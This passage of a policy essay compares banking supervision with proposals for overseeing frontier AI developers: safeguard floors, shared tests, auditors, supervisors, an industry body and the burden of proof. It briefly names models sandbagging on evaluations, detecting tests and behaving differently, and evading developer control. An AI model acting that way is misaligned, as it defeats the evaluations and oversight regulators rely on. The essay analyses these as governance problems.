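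METR could disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it kept control of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but still thought the report worth having. But METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For the redacted parts, the public is in much the same position as a bank's depositors, who have to trust that the supervisor has looked at the model.

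Long documents limit scrutiny too. Mowshowitz says the August report is 186 pages long, and Buhl and colleagues expect that long, technical safety cases will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a regulator has reviewed them properly. Scrutiny is easier in that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The ECB had to review models at 65 banks, whereas METR's examination of one developer's acceleration took about half a year of one person's work.

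Reviewers have less time than in banking, however. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research sixteen weeks after that date, on 5 November. If Anthropic was by then improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it had previously made in about 32. The ECB's review of banks' models took about five years, but an ordinary mortgage portfolio changes little in that time.

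## Which of the banking remedies could be used for AI

Bank regulators mostly let banks go on assessing their own risks, but they set a floor under the resulting capital requirements, compared banks' models on identical portfolios, and gave supervisors access to internal records and the power to reject a model. For AI developers, most checks of this kind are still proposals or voluntary promises. The floor is the hardest to copy, because AI has no standardised approach to compare with a developer's own argument.

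### Fixed safeguards as a floor

A floor for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards that a developer has to keep however convincing its safety argument is. These might include strong protection against theft of the model and constant monitoring of the AI agents that work inside the company.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, make the best case for fixed requirements. All five industries they surveyed combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off, even though this rarely happens. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. In finance, the regulators' stress tests are the fixed requirements. Touzet and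 colleagues want the same combination for AI, with fixed requirements for harms so severe that their probability must be zero.

Touzet and colleagues also explain why this is so difficult. Engineers can list the failures that an aircraft must survive and use physics to show that it will. Nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose AI model, which may also find a way round a carefully drafted rule. Nor can anyone safely stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards. They conclude that proofs of this kind are unworkable for current models and call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. But they expect fixed limits to become necessary at about the point when models can no longer be tested properly, which may come before the research succeeds.

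A more modest floor is possible now if it sets out what developers must do and doesn't require proof that a model will never do certain things. The leverage ratio is a better guide than the output floor because it needs no agreed measure of risk. A law could require the same minimum safeguards for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Its weakness is that it would treat safe and dangerous models alike, as the leverage ratio does with safe and risky assets. The minimum would also be partly arbitrary, but the Basel Committee's 72.5% output floor was partly arbitrary too.

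*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a minimum level of safeguards that rises automatically when a developer's capabilities grow faster, much as a bank's capital requirement rises with its risk-weighted assets. Three measures would determine this floor: one based on computing power, the total hours that testers have spent attacking the system, and a score for how robust the model's alignment is. An outsider can check the first two fairly easily, although hours measure effort and are a poor guide to what the testers found. The alignment score is more of a problem. If it comes from the developer's own tests, the floor depends on the assessment it is supposed to limit, and the Basel Committee's 2013 trading exercise suggested that such a floor may achieve little.

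### The same tests for every developer

The Basel Committee compared banks' methods by giving them the same portfolio. Two comparisons are possible for AI. One tester can run the same tests on every developer's models to find out which models have the most dangerous abilities. Or several developers can assess the same model to find out which of them tend to report low risks.

The second is closer to the banking exercise. Suppose three developers assess the same openly available model and put the chance that it enables a serious cyberattack within a year at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. A regulator would learn that the first developer's estimates may need a closer look, and that a risk that developer calls "low" could be the same as one the third calls "high", though it still wouldn't know which estimate was right.

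Most proposals are for the first kind. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would instead require every model from a leading developer, including those it uses only internally, to pass a set of safety evaluations before use.

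Test scores alone do not measure risk, but one panel of experts could interpret every developer's scores. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then estimated how likely an attacker with such a model would be to succeed at one step of an attack. If the same panel made such estimates for all developers, the results would at least be in the same unit.

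Developers may train their models for a test they know is coming, just as banks chose assets to suit fixed risk weights. Models may also all reach the top score, so that the test no longer distinguishes between them, or deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Changing the tests often helps with the first two problems. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that updates could take effect at once and a government agency could suspend them afterwards.

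Keeping the test questions secret would help too, but secrecy makes a regulator harder to hold to account. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates objected that the government's framework for reviewing models was confidential and asked Trump to publish it. The government can keep most of the benefits of both secrecy and accountability by publishing what it tests for and how it reaches a decision, but not the questions. The Federal Reserve faces a similar choice about how much of its stress test to disclose.

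Neither remedy deals with a model that can tell when it is being tested, whatever the test, and behaves differently as a result. Common tests are therefore more useful for finding differences between developers than for showing that any of their models is safe.

### Auditors whom the developer chooses

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At first the accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

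| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A published timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

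The companies have a deadline for hiring their auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That aim is sensible, but the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum standards, in which case they are not a floor in the Basel sense.

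In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations", which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that drug companies do not get the final say on whether their own trial results are good enough.

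*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, argues that developers would typically choose and pay such auditors, which gives the auditors a financial reason to be lenient when certifying them. Similarly, the banks that put together CDOs generally chose and paid the agencies that rated these securities, and those agencies gave their top rating to the tranches on which UBS lost most.

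Supporters can reply that a licensed auditor could lose its licence and that a law can forbid payment by results, but these safeguards help only with the current audit. An auditor that charges $5 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years would still put $45 million in fees after the first year at risk by writing a harsh first report. Some proposals would also make a lenient certificate more valuable. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and Connecticut is setting up a pilot in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

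AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. Insurance would give AI what banks have, a party with capital to lose if the estimate is wrong. But insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Thomas notes that private insurers of American nuclear plants offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. If a disaster costs $100 billion, an insurer with that limit pays 0.5% of it and has little reason to study losses above its limit.

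A simpler remedy is to have developers pay for audits without choosing their auditors. A public body could assign an auditor to each developer and fund the work with a levy on all developers. A developer could not then replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

### Supervisors with access to internal information

Auditors usually answer questions set in advance, but bank supervisors can also follow up whatever looks odd. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee AI developers the same way, with the power to gather private information and discretion over how to use it. Supervisors could read internal documents, watch meetings and interview staff at every level. They might begin with informal advice, and could go on to delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

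The law would forbid a company to train a model above a certain amount of computing power unless it accepted supervision. Unlike the investment banks in the SEC's programme, a developer could not opt out and carry on as before. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can work and where the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

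Continuous access is useful mainly because much of the danger may arise between releases. Developers concentrate their safety tests around a new model's launch, but by then they may have been using the model for months to help build the next one. Unlike an inspector who arrives at launch, a supervisor with regular access could see how a company uses its models before release and how its safety staff rate them.

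This kind of supervision is expensive, but only a few companies would need it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of six AI developers would take 120 people. Thomas gives $1 million a year as a rough benchmark for a good AI engineer. If each supervisor cost that much, the total would be $120 million a year. That is little compared with what these companies spend, but governments rarely pay such salaries. The Swiss banking supervisor already had this problem in 1996.

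The most serious objection is capture, in which supervisors come to serve the industry they oversee. This can happen because officials hope for a well-paid job at a company they supervise, or because years of daily contact lead them to share the company's view of what is reasonable. Continuous supervision makes the second kind of capture more likely than occasional audits do. It also makes capture harder to see, because supervisors must keep the secrets companies share with them, which leaves the public unable to judge whether they have been too lenient.

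Financial and nuclear regulators have developed some defences against supervisors becoming too close to the companies they oversee. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examine the same issue at several companies at once. The ECB's review of banks' models is good evidence for bringing in people who did not make the original decisions, because many of the problems it found were in models that national supervisors had approved. But rotation means that a supervisor who has just learned how one developer works must start again at another.

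Wills lists other drawbacks. Supervisors might use their powers arbitrarily or too eagerly, and companies may not know in advance what will satisfy them. Hackers would also have a new target if a government office held secrets from every leading developer. Supervisors can reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material on the company's premises and taking no copies.

The SEC's staff failed to act on problems at Bear Stearns, and none of these defences forces a supervisor to act. A rule requiring a written decision within a fixed time after a serious finding would at least put any inaction on record.

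### An industry body under government supervision

A rival proposal would leave most of the work to the industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms must join and fund it, and the SEC must approve its rules. Its budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's.

Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google adopted a version of the proposal in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. According to Thomas, Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC.

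A private regulatory body would have advantages over a government agency. It could pay market salaries and update its rules in months. Competing developers could agree on safety measures through it without breaking antitrust law, so a company that tested for longer would not lose customers to one that tested less. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private body.

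Capture is an even more obvious danger here, since the companies would help write their own rules. An AI body might have only a dozen member companies, all rich and influential. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that the board should have more independent members than industry members, as FINRA's does (12 to 10). The supervising agency could also write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

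Those are useful protections, but Thomas's method of appointment weakens the first. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from the industry members as well as from the independent ones, so the developers could reject anyone they expected to be strict. They would have no such veto over Wills's supervisors.

Choosing the SEC as the supervising agency would also be risky. The SEC has more experience than any other American agency in overseeing bodies of this kind, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge to judge AI models. He prefers to build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already evaluates advanced models.

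### Flexible rules at first

All these arrangements leave open how detailed the first rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know exactly what a speed limit allows, and the police can enforce it easily. The instruction can cover fog, ice and new kinds of vehicle, but somebody has to judge each case.

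Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and adding specific rules later. Their main reason is that nobody yet knows which practices work best. A detailed rule could force every developer to keep using a poor method and would discourage them from looking for a better one. Developers also employ many of the leading safety researchers, so a principle leaves the search for good methods to the people best able to do it.

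Regulating AI through broad principles has the same weakness as letting banks use their own models, because developers have a reason to choose a convenient interpretation. Schuett and colleagues recognise that developers' interests differ from the public's, so they tie flexibility to close oversight by regulators and independent third parties. They also want governments to build expertise urgently. Without that oversight, their proposal would leave developers largely to judge themselves.

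The proposal also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Experience in banking only partly supports this, because supervisors approved many models that later needed correcting. Judging an AI safety case may be even harder, because supervisors have no equivalent of loan default records to check it against.

Schuett and colleagues expect the rules to become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators learn, but set no date. In banking the change took more than twenty years, and by then the banks had spent heavily on their models and fought to keep them. AI developers will have similar reasons to defend whatever freedom the first rules give them. A law could guard against this by setting a deadline for the regulator to either write specific rules or explain publicly why it is too early.

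Schuett and colleagues think governments can already set some rules, such as what information developers must report about their models. A reporting rule is unlikely to lock in a bad safety method, and it would give regulators the records they need to write better rules later.

### Who has to prove what

A bank must satisfy its supervisor before it may use a model. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would instead have put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon,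 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The draft did provide for outside checks. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

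The arrangements differ most when the evidence is unclear, which for AI will be often:

| Arrangement | Who has to act or prove something | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit model | The bank must win approval | The bank uses the regulator's risk weights |
| Wills's supervision | The developer must accept supervision before training | The supervisor can delay the release |
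| Thomas's industry body | The developer's model must pass tests | The model stays out of use |
| White House accord | The developer must hire an auditor | The developer decides |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must convince a judge | The release goes ahead |

Small probabilities of great harm are especially hard to prove in court. Suppose each of ten models has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If judges block only models that are more likely than not to cause one, they will block none of the ten. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder, because a model may give criminals an ability that they take a year to use.

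Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The government had acted without such a law earlier in 2026. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its new model, Fable 5, and lifted the controls after informal negotiations.

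That episode is also the best argument for Anthropic's side. If officials can shut down a product without publishing their evidence or facing a judge, they can do so for bad reasons, and a company has no reliable way to challenge them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the draft as a set of "sensible policies" and promised to revise it after the criticism. But a court can protect a developer from arbitrary decisions by asking whether the regulator had good reasons for finding its safety case inadequate, without making the government prove a catastrophe is near.

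A regulator that put the whole burden of proof on the developer would block every advanced model, because no company can show from experience that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. Bank supervisors can reject a bank's risk model without stopping the bank from lending, because it can still lend under the standardised approach. AI regulators need a similar fallback so that they can reject a safety case without banning the model. A developer with a weak safety case might, for example, offer its model only to vetted customers over the internet, with fixed safeguards and the ability to withdraw it at once.
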